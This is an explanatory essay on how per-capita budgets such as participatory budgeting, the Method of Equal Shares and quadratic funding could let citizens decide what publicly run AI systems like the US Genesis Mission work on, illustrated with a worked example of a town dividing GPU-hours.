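# Per-capita budget mechanisms for steering what publicly run AI systems work on

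## What is being steered, and who steers it now?

A publicly run AI system is an AI model, or a computing platform for AI, that a public body owns or directs. Governments in the United States and Europe now run several. Some are language models, which interpret and produce text, and others are supercomputers on which researchers train and run models. Their capacity is limited, so time used to simulate a fusion reactor is unavailable for research on childhood cancer. Officials and scientists currently decide which problems the systems work on. A per-capita budget would give part of that decision to citizens by giving each an equal amount of money, credits or compute (processor time) to spend on the problems they choose.

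The Genesis Mission in the United States is the fullest example of a publicly run AI system. President Trump launched it on 24 November 2025 with the White House's *Executive Order 14363* (2025), which put the Department of Energy in charge of a platform joining supercomputers, federal scientific datasets, AI models and automated laboratories. Spain has built ALIA, a family of open language models in Spanish, Catalan, Valencian, Basque and Galician. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center coordinates the project and trains the models on MareNostrum 5, a public supercomputer. The European Union is setting up a network of "AI factories", computing centres built around publicly funded supercomputers, with larger "gigafactories" to follow. An investment initiative meant to mobilise €200 billion backs the network.

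In their November 2026 essay *Who Decides What Public Money Builds*, Cominassi and Bani ask who pays for programmes of this kind, who controls them, and who decides their purpose. They credit ALIA with being clear about who pays. They are less satisfied with Europe's wider plans, because measures that secure computing capacity don't settle what the capacity is for. The question of purpose is easier to examine in the American case, because the government there wrote a numbered list of its purposes and left a record of how the list came about.

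### How the Genesis Mission got its list

Section 4 of the executive order sets out the procedure. The president gave the Secretary of Energy 60 days to list at least 20 challenges "of national importance" that AI might help solve. The list had to cover six fields: advanced manufacturing, biotechnology, critical materials, nuclear fission and fusion, quantum information science, and semiconductors. The president's science adviser then had 30 days to review it and work with other agencies on a longer version. Every year after that, the secretary revises the list in consultation with the adviser and the agencies, considering progress, new national needs and the administration's research priorities.

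Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science, leads the mission. *DOE Prepares Scientific Challenges for Genesis Mission* (Zhang, 2026) reports his remarks on the technical side of the choice, made at Brookhaven National Laboratory shortly before the list came out. Gil said that some problems lack suitable data and others need AI methods that do not exist yet. He said a well-suited problem has good "data scaling laws", meaning that a model's performance on it keeps improving as the model grows and trains on more data, and that teams working on such problems should get a lot more compute. The department has to choose among problems because it has less than the laboratories and universities could use, a gap Gil called "massive".

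On 12 February 2026 the Department of Energy published 26 challenges for the Genesis Mission. According to its *Energy Department Announces 26 Genesis Mission Science and Technology Challenges* (2026), officials selected each one for its potential to bring measurable benefits to Americans and to speed up work through the mission's platforms, facilities and partnerships with industry. These criteria are loose enough to admit almost anything the department does. The full list, the department's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges*, gives a problem, an AI solution, a "justification" and a national impact for each challenge. The justifications in the opening entries mostly list what the department already has. For biotechnology, that includes a genome institute at Lawrence Berkeley, a molecular sciences laboratory at Pacific Northwest and a biomass facility at Idaho. For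 nuclear cleanup, a liability that the department puts at $540 billion, it includes more than 30 years of operating data from the department's own waste-processing plants. These are good reasons for the Department of Energy to be the body that takes on these problems, but they hardly explain why these problems should come before others.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a science policy think tank, reached a similar view in the summer of 2026, finding that the 26 challenges came largely from research projects already under way at the department's 17 national laboratories. The challenge on faster and cheaper nuclear energy, for instance, extends work at Idaho National Laboratory on digital twins, computer models that replicate a real process. The challenge on the electricity grid extends grid simulations at the National Laboratory of the Rockies in Colorado.

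Choosing in this way is defensible. A scientific model is most likely to succeed at a laboratory with decades of data and staff who understand them, and Gil's scaling criterion supports the same choice. But a search that begins with existing projects will miss problems that none of the participating laboratories is working on. The list's later history supports this. None of the 26 original challenges was about curing or preventing a particular human disease. In July 2026, after the health department and other agencies had joined, the list grew to 33, and the current version, the Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission*, opens with four health challenges: chronic disease, drug discovery, childhood cancer and the health of veterans. Childhood cancer was already a problem in February, so its addition reflects a change in which agencies took part in the drafting.

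### The money, the critics and the public

The department announced $320 million in December 2025 for projects to start building the platform. It then invited research teams to apply for a further $293 million to work on the challenges. In July 2026 it picked 278 projects after a merit review, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofit organisations four. The largest is a three-year, $60 million project in nuclear energy. Twelve bigger awards, worth $159 million together, followed in October, and the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) put the first year's total at 297 projects. Researchers had submitted more than 5,000 proposals, according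 to EconoTimes' *Nvidia says Genesis Mission has launched hundreds of projects* (2026), which relays a blog post by Nvidia.

Total commitments to the Genesis Mission are larger than these awards. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) covers commitments from more than 15 agencies, partly in money and partly in datasets and facilities. Spread over roughly 340 million residents, $5 billion comes to about $15 a head. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that companies including Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also contributed to the consortium that links the mission with industry and universities.

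It is harder to say how much of the public money is new. IFP traced most of the funding for the platform and the first call to the department's ordinary annual appropriations or to funds the laboratories direct themselves. The president's science adviser told Congress in July that total federal research funding would fall in 2027, according to Kovac's *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (2026). Gil disputes reports that his office is diverting research funds to Genesis, according to Zhang's *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (2026). Either way, an outsider cannot easily tell what the country gave up to pursue the challenges on the list.

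IFP's main complaint is that there are too many goals. The executive order compares the mission to the Manhattan Project, but IFP notes that the Manhattan Project "had one goal, not 26". It argues that having so many goals leaves the department unable to explain to Congress or the public what success would look like, and gives each goal less money and attention than it needs. The department's call for applications also listed 21 priority areas that only partly matched the 26 challenges, and IFP could not tell whether the department's first priority was the challenges or the general-purpose platform. IFP recommended choosing a few outcomes with numerical targets, such as how much cheaper electricity should become, but the list of goals instead grew by seven.

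IFP also explains why the department might find it hard to shorten its list of challenges. Different laboratories work on different challenges, so any shorter list favours some laboratories over others, and members of Congress may resist funding a mission that does nothing for their own state or district. This is a prediction, and IFP cites no lawmaker who has defended a challenge on these grounds, but it fits what happened in July.

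The public's role was indirect. Voters elected the president who signed the order, and they elect the Congress that pays for it. LawAI, a legal research institute, points out that an executive order cannot create new funding, so the later stages depend on Congress. A House subcommittee left out the money the president had requested for a new Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum to support the mission. Scientists could apply for awards, and companies could sign agreements with the department, but the executive order contains no step at which the public comments on the challenges, ranks them or votes on them. An American who thinks flood forecasting matters more than particle accelerators has no better way to act on that view than voting for president, which happens every four years and involves every other issue too.

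### What a budget would add

An objective input is information about what people want, in a form that can set an AI system's tasks, compute shares or goals. "The government should do more about floods" is too vague for an operator to act on, whereas "Flood forecasting gets 22 per cent of next year's processor time" is specific enough to carry out. A vote for president is a poor objective input because the election result, though numerically precise, contains almost no information about what voters want done about floods.

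Per-capita budgets produce objective inputs directly, because citizens express their wishes in the units the system consumes, or in units that convert into them. The budget may consist of money, compute, or credits that have no use outside the mechanism. Designers have proposed several ways to turn the spending into a decision. In participatory budgeting, residents vote on which public projects to fund from a fixed sum. In quadratic funding, a central pool tops up people's contributions by a formula that favours projects with many contributors. In a voucher scheme, each person receives an equal entitlement and gives it to a recipient or provider of their choice.

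All of this covers two different activities, and arguments about equal budgets go wrong when they confuse the two. The first is private use. Suppose that each citizen receives ten GPU-hours, a GPU-hour being one graphics processor running for one hour. One citizen uses hers to have an AI model tutor her son and check her tax return, while her neighbour uses his to compose music. Neither needs the other's agreement, the benefit goes to the person who used the hours, and no rule is needed to combine their choices. Most proposals to give everyone a share of compute are about private use.

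Now suppose that the same citizens want a new antibiotic, and that the search takes 500 GPU-hours. A fiftieth of the search would not produce a fiftieth of a cure, so fifty people have to pool their entire allowances. If the search succeeds, people who contributed nothing can use the drug too. The hours spent on it are no longer available for projects that other people wanted more. Shared priorities like this one need a rule for deciding when a project has enough support, and they give each citizen a reason to let others contribute. Economists call goods of this kind public goods. We can infer little about how people will behave when the spending is for everyone from how satisfied they are when they spend a private allowance well. The Genesis challenges are nearly all shared priorities, as are most of the things for which governments would want a national AI system.

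### Equal budgets or elected governments?

The most obvious attraction of a per-capita budget is that every citizen starts with the same amount. A market also lets people steer AI by spending, but people with more money steer more. Government programmes are unequal too, since a laboratory with an existing project or a company with computing credits to offer gets a hearing that an ordinary resident does not. Only their means are equal under a per-capita budget, though. Someone who depends on the benefits office receives the same ten hours as someone who will never use it, and a critic may fairly ask why the budget takes no account of need.

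Budgets also let people express how much they care. Under a single vote, a speaker of a minority language who badly wants an AI system to understand her counts as much as someone with a faint preference for something else. With ten hours to divide, she can put all ten into the speech model while others spread theirs across several projects. Budgets also make people choose between goals. A survey respondent can say that AI should work on cancer, floods and clean energy, but someone dividing a fixed budget can give more to one only by giving less to the others. This matters for a programme like Genesis because its real priorities depend on how it divides compute among its 33 challenges, and the list alone is compatible with nearly any division.

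The published case for public AI comes close to arguing for equal budgets but does not propose them. *How public AI can strengthen democracy* (Sanders, Schneier and Eisen, 2024) calls for a federal agency that would build AI models under political rather than market oversight. It wants the public to take part in decisions such as which data to train on and how to share out access when demand exceeds computing capacity. It also warns that technologies on which daily life depends should not be uprooted every time the politics change. That concern applies to budgets too, since a three-year nuclear project would suffer if citizens could withdraw its hours after one year.

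There are other arguments for leaving the choice to governments and experts. Citizens do not know which problems have good scaling laws, and learning enough about the 33 Genesis challenges to allocate a budget sensibly would take more time than most people would give it. Nine of the challenges concern protecting the nation from threats, including tracing nuclear material to its source and designing weapon components, and some of the evidence needed to judge them is secret. Citizens may also struggle to choose basic research, because its uses are unknown when it is funded. IFP notes that the gene-editing method CRISPR and the protein-structure model AlphaFold both owe something to small, early investments by the Department of Energy, and it is hard to imagine a large group of citizens choosing to make them. Finally, voters can dismiss a government that chooses badly, but they have no equivalent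 way to hold citizens responsible for how they spend their hours.

This case is convincing for the questions that experts are good at. Whether a model of childhood cancer will improve with more data is a technical matter, and a majority can be wrong about it. But a doctorate in physics does not help much in deciding how much relief from floods to give up for a better chance of a new antibiotic. The officials who drew up the Genesis list judged what was feasible and what was important in one step, and by IFP's account they started from what the laboratories were already doing. Citizens should therefore be compared with that process, which has biases of its own, rather than with disinterested experts weighing the national good.

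That does not show that citizens would choose better. A sensible compromise would have experts decide which projects are feasible and what resources each needs, and let citizens divide the hours among the feasible ones. Weapons work and much of basic physics would stay outside the scheme. The weakness of this compromise is that whoever decides which projects to list makes a large part of the choice before citizens do.

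Preliminary searches found no publicly run AI system whose work citizens have set by spending budgets, though one may exist. Taiwan has asked ordinary people how AI should behave, and citizens' panels elsewhere have discussed it, but the participants had no budgets to spend. The evidence on how people behave with equal budgets therefore comes mostly from cities, online grant rounds and laboratory experiments, and each use of it needs an argument for how well it applies to AI.

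### One hundred citizens and 1,000 GPU-hours

An invented example makes the mechanisms easier to compare. A town of 100 citizens owns an AI system with 1,000 GPU-hours to give out, and each citizen receives ten. The four projects on offer need far fewer GPU-hours than real ones would, but only the proportions matter.

| Project | Cost (GPU-hours) | Supporters | Supporters' combined budget (GPU-hours) |
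|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic search | 500 | 55 citizens | 550 |
| Benefits-office assistant | 400 | the same 55 citizens | the same 550 |
| Flood forecasting | 300 | 30 other citizens | 300 |
| Minority-language speech model | 150 | the remaining 15 citizens | 150 |

The four projects together need 1,350 hours, but the town has only 1,000. It can run both projects that the 55 support, which takes 900 hours and leaves too few for either of the others. Or it can run flood forecasting, the speech model and one of the majority's two projects, which takes 950 hours with the antibiotic search or 850 with the assistant.

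If the town funds the antibiotic search and the assistant, 55 people get two projects they support and 45 get none. If it funds flood forecasting, the speech model and one of those two, everyone gets exactly one. Adding up the supported projects each citizen gets, the first option scores 110 and the second scores 100. A town that wants the highest total will therefore give the 45 nothing, although they brought 450 of the 1,000 hours. The supporters of flood forecasting and of the speech model have just enough hours to cover their own projects, while the 55 have enough for either of theirs but not both. Whether the town should decide on that basis depends on whether the ten hours belong to each citizen or are only a way of counting votes.

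## How does participatory budgeting turn ballots into spending?

Most cities that let residents vote on public spending treat the money as a single fund and choose projects by counting votes. A handful now treat the money as equal shares, one for each voter, and finance a project only if its supporters' shares can cover the cost. The same ballots can produce very different spending under the two approaches.

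Participatory budgeting began in Porto Alegre, Brazil, in 1989. More than 7,000 jurisdictions now use it, according to Flanigan and Volić (2026) in *The New Mathematics of Democracy*. Residents suggest projects, a smaller group turns the suggestions into a list with costs, and then the wider population votes. Researchers have studied the vote much more closely than the drafting of the list, the stage at which experts would screen projects for a publicly run AI system.

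### What goes on the ballot

On an approval ballot, voters tick as many projects as they like. Most cities set a limit, which makes it a k-approval ballot, where k is the limit. *Designing Digital Voting Systems for Citizens* (Yang, Hausladen and colleagues, 2023) lists limits from three projects in Rome to 15 in Warsaw. These ballots are quick to fill in, but they don't record trade-offs. A citizen of the invented town could tick the antibiotic search, the benefits-office assistant and flood forecasting, which together need 1,200 hours when the town has 1,000, and her ballot wouldn't show which of them she would give up.

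A knapsack ballot lets her pick any set of projects whose total cost fits the town's whole budget, so she has to drop one of the three. Flanigan and Volić report that cities have used knapsack ballots as the main ballot in 32 votes on an online platform run by Stanford University, and that voters there often chose cheaper projects than they did with k-approval. A knapsack ballot records only the voter's favourite combination, not what she would accept instead.

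The largest controlled comparison of ballots favours a simple one, k-approval. Fairstein, Benadè and Gal (2023), in *Participatory Budgeting Design for the Real World*, recruited just over 1,800 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each person voted once, using one of six ballots in one of four made-up city elections, with about 75 people in each of the 24 combinations. On average, 58 of the 75 passed a check that they remembered their own vote. People using k-approval learned and completed their ballot fastest. They also rated it highest for capturing what they wanted, although it records less information than a ballot on which voters divide 100 points among the projects. More people failed the memory check with the points ballot than with any other.

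Yang and colleagues got a different result with 180 students at Zurich's two main universities, who voted on the same 24 projects using six different ballots and then ranked the ballots. The students preferred ranking five projects or dividing ten points among five, and they ranked unlimited approval last. This design is better for learning which ballot people like, because Fairstein's participants had no other ballot to compare theirs with. However, university students are better equipped than most voters to handle complicated ballots. The choice of ballot may also matter less than it seems, because ticking five projects distributed votes in much the same way as the more elaborate ballots did.

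### The greedy rule

Nearly every city counts these ballots with the greedy rule, which funds the project with the most votes, then the next that still fits, until the money runs out. In the invented town, the antibiotic search and the assistant have the most votes, so the town funds both and the other 45 citizens get nothing. The majority's equal shares total 550 hours, so 350 of the 900 hours spent come from the shares of people who voted for neither project.

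A group can control the whole budget without being a majority. *An Empirical Analysis of Participatory Budgeting in Amsterdam* (Nelissen, 2023) describes an imaginary town with four districts of 10,000, 9,900, 9,800 and 9,700 people, each voting only for their own district's projects. Every project in the largest district gets more votes than any project elsewhere, so about a quarter of the voters decide how to spend the whole budget.

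Funding the most popular projects first is simple, and it also comes close to maximizing total benefit if people benefit in proportion to the money spent on projects they support.

### The Method of Equal Shares

Peters, Pierczyński and Skowron proposed the alternative for participatory budgeting in 2021. Voters fill in an ordinary approval ballot and never handle money. The equal budgets are used only in counting the votes, which works as follows in the invented town.

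1. Give each of the 100 citizens an account with ten hours.
2. For each unfunded project, find the smallest payment, ρ, that would cover its cost if every supporter paid ρ, or emptied her account where she has less than ρ left. If the supporters' accounts together hold less than the cost, the project is unaffordable for now.
3. Fund the project with the smallest ρ and take the payments out of its supporters' accounts.
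4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no remaining project is affordable.

In symbols, a project is affordable at ρ when

cost = Σ min(bᵢ, ρ),

where the sum runs over the project's supporters and bᵢ is what supporter i has left.

The assistant would take 400/55 = 7.27 hours from each of its 55 supporters, and the antibiotic search would take 9.09 from each of its own. Flood forecasting and the speech model would each take ten hours per supporter. The assistant needs the least per supporter, so it is funded first. Its supporters then have 2.73 hours each, or 150 in total, which is too few to fund the antibiotic search. Flood forecasting and the speech model are funded next, and each uses all of its supporters' hours. Every citizen gets exactly one project, and 150 hours stay unspent.

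Equal Shares guarantees a property called extended justified representation. If a group of citizens all support the same set of projects, and their equal shares would cover its cost, then at least one of them must support at least as many funded projects as the set contains. The 30 supporters of flood forecasting are such a group, and the greedy rule doesn't meet this condition for them. According to *Proportionality Degree in Participatory Budgeting* (2026), Equal Shares is the only known rule for approval ballots that both meets the condition and runs fast enough for large elections.

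So far, each funded project has counted as one unit of benefit, whatever its size. The town can instead measure benefit by cost, so that a 500-hour project counts for more than a 400-hour one. The affordability condition then becomes cost = Σ min(bᵢ, ρ × uᵢ), where uᵢ is supporter i's benefit and ρ is the number of hours she contributes per unit of it. Each supporter of the assistant now contributes 7.27/400, or 1/55 of an hour per unit, and each supporter of the antibiotic search contributes 9.09/500, also 1/55. The two projects tie because they have the same number of supporters. If the town breaks the tie in favour of the antibiotic search, it spends 950 hours instead of 850, and every citizen still gets one project.

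Cities that use Equal Shares normally measure a project's benefit by its cost. This approximation is tolerable for playgrounds but worse for computing, where a wasteful model that needs 500 hours would count for more than an efficient one that does the same job in 200. Counting every project equally instead favours small projects, even when a large one would do much more good.

A government might want to reserve some hours for work it has already chosen and let citizens decide the rest. *Mixed Voting Rules for Participatory Budgeting* (2026) sets out several ways to do this with Equal Shares. The simplest splits the remaining hours equally among all voters. Another first deducts the hours for reserved projects from the shares of voters who support them, so those voters have fewer hours left for their own choices.

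### Unspent hours

Equal Shares often leaves part of the budget unspent, as with the 150 idle hours in the example. In *Method of Equal Shares with Bounded Overspending*, Papasotiropoulos, Pishbin and colleagues (2024) tested several rules on 1,274 real elections from Pabulib, a public library of participatory budgeting data. Without additions, Equal Shares spent an average of 45 per cent of the budget. Money is left over when the supporters of the remaining projects have slightly too little left to fund them.

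Suppose the town's list has a fifth project, a timetable planner for schools that needs 60 hours. Ten of the assistant's 55 supporters back it, and so do five of the flood group. Each pays four hours, the lowest payment per supporter, so the planner wins first. The assistant wins next. Ten of its supporters have only six hours left and pay all six, so the other 45 pay 7.56 each. The speech model then wins as before. But the flood group now has 280 hours, 20 short of what it needs, so its project isn't funded, and the count ends with 390 hours unspent.

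Cities deal with this through a completion rule, usually add-one, which raises every account by one unit and reruns the whole count. It repeats this until no other project fits or the result exceeds the real budget. If the result exceeds the budget, it returns the previous one. With 11 hours each, the flood group has 310 hours left after funding the planner, so flood forecasting goes ahead and the town uses 910 hours. The accounts now total 1,100 hours, more than the town has, but this is harmless as long as the funded projects stay within the real budget of 1,000. Completion cannot help in the original four-project version, because only the antibiotic search is left and it needs 500 hours.

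Add-one can also stop too soon. Kraiczy, Robinson and Elkind (2025), in *Streamlining Equal Shares*, found a real vote in which a larger account size added an asphalt project that put spending over budget. Add-one stopped there, with less than 15 per cent of the budget spent. At a still larger account size, a gravel project would have replaced the asphalt one and the city would have spent 60 per cent. Their completion rule moves straight to the next account size at which anything changes, so it does not miss such cases. It works on a simplified version of Equal Shares in which everyone who pays for a project pays the same amount.

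Completion matters more for computing than for city budgets because unused processor time cannot be saved, whereas a city can carry unspent money into the next year.

### Dividing compute by percentages

An operator can split processor time much more finely than a city can split a playground, so it could ask each citizen what percentage of the hours each purpose should get. Suppose each of the 55 gives 50 per cent to the antibiotic search and 50 per cent to the assistant, the 30 give everything to flood forecasting, and the 15 give everything to the speech model.

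The obvious way to combine these ballots is to take the mean. That gives 275 hours to each of the majority's projects, 300 to floods and 150 to speech, as if every citizen had spent her own ten hours. But the mean gives voters a reason to exaggerate. Someone who wants 40 per cent for floods, and expects the mean to be 30, gets closest to 40 by writing 100.

Medians resist this, because moving an extreme ballot further out does not change the middle one. The plain medians here are 50, 50, 0 and 0 per cent, which is also the division with the smallest total distance from the citizens' ballots. Flanigan and Volić note that a rule that minimises this distance gives voters no reason to misreport if they want a result as close as possible to their own ballot. But the division shows that the majority can take everything under a divisible budget too. Plain medians also usually fail to add up to 100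 per cent.

*Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals* (2019) describes a family of rules that make the shares add up to 100 per cent and can soften the majority's advantage. For each project, the rule adds 101 artificial ballots, called phantoms, to the 100 real ones and takes the median of all 201. In one version the phantoms are evenly spaced, for example at 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 100 per cent. The town's medians would then be 50, 50, 30 and 15, which add up to 145. The rule therefore moves the phantoms closer together, to about 0.65 points apart, so that the medians total 100. Under every rule in the family, voters cannot gain by misreporting, again assuming they want a result close to their honest ballot.

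*Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals with Proportionality Guarantees* (2022) calls such a rule proportional if it matches the mean whenever each voter backs a single project. The version with equal intervals is proportional in this sense. But in the invented town, the majority splits its ballots between two projects, and this version gives those projects 71 per cent of the hours although their supporters are 55 per cent of the citizens.

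We can take each citizen's benefit to be the hours spent on projects she supports. The Nash product rule multiplies all 100 benefits and picks the division of hours with the largest product. If anyone's benefit is zero, so is the product, so the rule cannot leave a small group with nothing. In the town, it gives 550 hours to the majority's two projects, split between them in any way, 300 to floods and 150 to speech.

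The product rule gives the same result as the mean here, but the two differ when groups overlap. Suppose the group of 15 also liked flood forecasting and split their ballots evenly between it and speech. The mean would give flood forecasting 375 hours and speech 75, while the product rule would give flood forecasting all 450. The group of 30 would gain 75 hours, and the group of 15 would lose nothing because all 450 hours would still go to projects they support.

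| Rule | Antibiotic search (needs 500) | Assistant (needs 400) | Flood forecasting (needs 300) | Speech model (needs 150) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 275 | 275 | 300 | 150 |
| Plain median | 500 | 500 | 0 | 0 |
| Median with phantoms (rounded) | 355 | 355 | 194 | 97 |
| Nash product | 550 between the two | (shared) | 300 | 150 |
| Fractional Equal Shares | 150 | 400 | 300 | 150 |

The last row shows Papasotiropoulos and colleagues' version of Equal Shares, which can fund part of a project. With each project again counting as one unit, the majority funds the whole assistant and puts its remaining 150 hours into the antibiotic search.

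Projects may be indivisible even though the compute they use can be divided. The mean leaves both of the majority's projects unfinished, and the median with phantoms finishes no projects. Percentages therefore suit ongoing purposes, such as flood research in general, where another hour of compute always adds a little more. A vote on whole projects is safer when a project is worthless until complete.

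### What changes when a city counts differently

Nelissen recounted the ballots from 35 votes that Amsterdam held between 2019 and 2022 to see how much the choice of rule matters in practice. The median vote had about 3,200 voters, 34 projects and €250,000 to spend. Equal Shares would have moved 17 or 21 per cent of the money to different projects, depending on the completion rule. The share of voters with at least one funded project would have risen from 94 per cent to 96 or 97, which is roughly 70 more people in a typical vote. In one district, Equal Shares would have dropped a set of fountains and a playground makeover, together costing €147,000, and funded 14 smaller projects for almost exactly the same sum.

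That gain is modest, partly because the greedy rule left so few people out in Amsterdam. There was more to gain in Wieliczka, a Polish town that adopted Equal Shares in 2023. The method left 18 per cent of voters there with nothing, while the greedy rule would have left 28 per cent, according to Flanigan and Volić. Other adopters include Świecie in Poland, Assen in the Netherlands and Winterthur in Switzerland. *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025) describes how a committee of 38 residents in Winterthur used a variant to fund cultural projects.

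The best-documented real vote, summarised in *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (Pournaras, 2025), took place in the Swiss town of Aarau, also in 2023. There, 1,703 residents each divided ten points among at least three of 33 projects competing for 50,000 Swiss francs. Equal Shares funded 17 projects, ten more than the greedy rule would have funded with the same ballots. It left out the third and sixth most popular projects, both expensive, and paid for 12 cheaper ones instead.

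The comparison probably makes Equal Shares look somewhat better than it is. Residents knew the counting rule when they proposed projects, and the average proposal's share of the budget was 48 per cent smaller than is typical under the greedy rule, so a greedy election would have had a different list of projects. Pournaras also reports that support for the new method grew between a survey before the vote and one after it. But 3,593 people answered the first survey and only 808 answered the second, and people who liked the process may have been more likely to answer again.

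Fairstein and colleagues also found that Equal Shares gives more stable results than the greedy method. They drew 40 voters at random from each of their set-ups, counted the votes, and repeated this 200 times. Equal Shares funded nearly the same projects whichever 40 they drew and whichever ballot people had used. The greedy results varied much more, though they varied less with knapsack ballots than with other ballots. The pattern held in samples of 10 to 30 voters. However, the sampling left voters out at random, and people who skip a real vote differ from those who turn up.

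People also seem to find Equal Shares results fairer. Yang and colleagues showed their students two sets of winning projects, labelled only A and B, which they had computed from simulated ballots using the greedy rule and Equal Shares. On a scale from 1 to 5, the students rated the fairness of the greedy result 2.99 and the Equal Shares result 3.61. After an explanation, the scores were 2.97 and 3.93. Students judged the greedy result fairer when it funded more of their own choices, but their view of the Equal Shares result did not depend significantly on how many of their choices it funded.

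### What Equal Shares costs

Whether Equal Shares lowers average satisfaction depends on the measure. In Amsterdam, it slightly lowered satisfaction measured as the money spent on projects a voter supports. On that measure, Papasotiropoulos and colleagues found that Equal Shares with completion delivered 84 per cent as much as the greedy rule across their 1,274 votes. When they instead counted the votes or points given to the winning projects, regardless of cost, it delivered 20 per cent more than the greedy rule, as voters got more of the projects they asked for, though smaller ones.

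Maharjan, Majumdar and Pournaras (2024), in *Fair Voting Outcomes with Impact and Novelty Compromises?*, recounted 345 participatory budgeting elections using Equal Shares and found that it moved money from public space, urban greenery and public transport to welfare, culture and education. The share of spending on public space fell by a mean of 7 percentage points. Most of these cities had voted under the greedy rule, and residents might have proposed cheaper infrastructure if they had expected Equal Shares. In Aarau and Wieliczka, where residents did expect it, some of the loss disappeared.

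A 2020 vote in the Polish district of Helenka shows how badly Equal Shares can go wrong. There, 403 people supported new sports facilities that cost the entire budget of 310,000, and 11 people supported a plant sculpture that cost 6,000. Each voter's equal share was about 750, so the 11 could afford their sculpture, while the 403 fell just short of the price of the sports facilities. Equal Shares would have funded the sculpture and left 97 per cent of voters with nothing. No completion rule could have helped, since too little money would have remained for the sports facilities.

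Papasotiropoulos and colleagues designed a variant of Equal Shares that lets supporters overspend their accounts by a limited amount, and it would have chosen the sports facilities. When one group wants a project that takes the whole budget and everyone else wants a cheap one, the variant picks the large project once its support passes about 62 per cent. The variant lacks the strict guarantee to small groups, but in practice it leaves slightly fewer voters with nothing than ordinary Equal Shares does.

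Equal Shares is also harder to explain than the greedy rule. Among the Zurich students who read how each rule works, 87 per cent said they understood the greedy rule well and 49 per cent said the same of Equal Shares. They still rated Equal Shares fairer. That is encouraging, but the students had at most 20 francs at stake, and none had seen a favourite project come third in the vote and go unfunded. An agency that turned down a popular cancer model would have to explain to the model's supporters why it lost despite getting more votes than most of the winners.

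The loss of large projects is the more serious difficulty for AI. Pournaras suggests breaking them into stages, as a city might build a network of bike lanes over several years. This suits some computing work, such as a search for antibiotics that screens a different family of molecules each year, but not a single large training run, because a half-trained model may be useless. The other remedy is to cap the size of projects. Papasotiropoulos and colleagues saw no case like Helenka among votes in which every project cost 30 per cent of the budget or less, but a cap at that level would remove both of the majority's projects from the invented town's ballot.

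## How does quadratic funding work, and what does it assume?

In quadratic funding, people contribute to projects instead of filling in ballots, and a matching pool tops up what they give. Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, and the economists Hitzig and Weyl proposed it in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods* (2018) as a solution to the free-rider problem.

Free riders let others pay for a public good. Suppose 25 households live in a valley that floods, and each extra dollar spent on a flood model is worth ten cents to each household. The dollar brings $2.50 of benefit in total, so it is well worth spending. But a household that pays the dollar gets back only ten cents, so none pays. Voting on the amount avoids free riding, but a majority vote tends to produce the amount the median voter wants. The best amount depends on the mean benefit, so a vote can underfund a project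 that matters a great deal to a few people.

### The formula and its proof

If person i contributes cᵢ, the project receives

F = (Σ √cᵢ)².

If 25 people give $1 each, the square roots of their contributions add up to 25, so their project receives 25 squared, or $625, of which $600 comes from the matching pool. If one person gives $25, the square root is 5, so the project receives 5 squared, or $25, with no match. This makes sense if the donor is the only one who benefits, because there are then no free riders for the match to make up for.

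The proof that the formula funds projects efficiently takes only a few steps. Let Vᵢ(F) be what the project is worth to person i, in dollars, when its funding is F. She chooses her contribution to make Vᵢ(F) − cᵢ as large as possible. Write S for the sum of everyone's square roots, so that F = S². A small addition to her contribution then raises the project's funding by S/√cᵢ times as much. She keeps giving until the last dollar is worth exactly a dollar to her:

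Vᵢ′(F) × S/√cᵢ = 1, or Vᵢ′(F) = √cᵢ/S.

Here Vᵢ′(F) is the value to her of one more dollar of funding, and √cᵢ/S is her share of the sum of square roots. Everyone's shares add up to 1, so adding the equations for all contributors gives

Σ Vᵢ′(F) = 1.

This is the condition for efficient funding. The last dollar spent brings the group exactly a dollar of benefit, so spending less would forgo benefits worth more than they cost, and spending more would cost more than it was worth. In the example, someone who values another dollar of funding at four cents should give $1, because at that point her contribution raises the funding at a rate of $25 per dollar. If all 25 people value it at four cents, another dollar of funding is worth exactly a dollar to the group.

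### When the pool runs short

The proof assumes that the pool can pay whatever the formula requires. With $1 contributions, 25 people need a match of $600, and 250 people need $62,250. Real pools run out, and the usual response is to scale down every match by the same factor. If the pool holds $300, the 25 contributors' project gets $325 instead of $625. If five other people now give $5 each to a second project, the formula calls for a $100 match for that project. The two matches total $700, so the pool pays three-sevenths of each, and the first project's match falls from $300 to $257 although it has lost no supporters.

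Scaling down the match also makes people want to give less. When the pool pays half the match, a contributor's last dollar raises the project's funding by $13 instead of $25. She therefore stops giving sooner, when another dollar would still bring the group almost $2 of benefit. Buterin and colleagues showed that if the operator fixes the scaling factor in advance, all projects with many contributors are underfunded by about the same proportion, so the money is still divided among them roughly as it should be.

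An operator who does not know what people will give cannot choose in advance the factor that uses up the pool, so in practice operators calculate it after people have given. Freitas (2023), in *Some thoughts on quadratic funding*, points out that nobody has proved this version efficient. Pasquini (2020), in *Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements*, found that the shortfall differs between projects, and that these differences grow as the pool shrinks relative to what the formula requires.

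Pasquini also measured the size of that gap in two 2020 rounds on Gitcoin, an online platform that mainly funds open-source software. In the first round, paying the full amounts set by the formula would have required between 12 and 20 times the available pool in the three main categories. In the second, it would have required 50 times the pool in two of them and 120 times in the third. Donors enlarged the pool by a quarter halfway through the first round, but this hardly changed the ratio. At these ratios, the formula determines only how projects share a fixed sum, not how much money each should have.

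Some operators also cap the share of the pool that one project can take. According to *Social contract of the gitcoin public goods treasury* (2026), a history posted on Gitcoin's forum, a cap of 2.5 per cent in the platform's twelfth round affected 10 of 758 projects and moved about $414,000 to the others. The efficiency proof does not justify such a cap, which rests on a separate judgement that no project should get too much.

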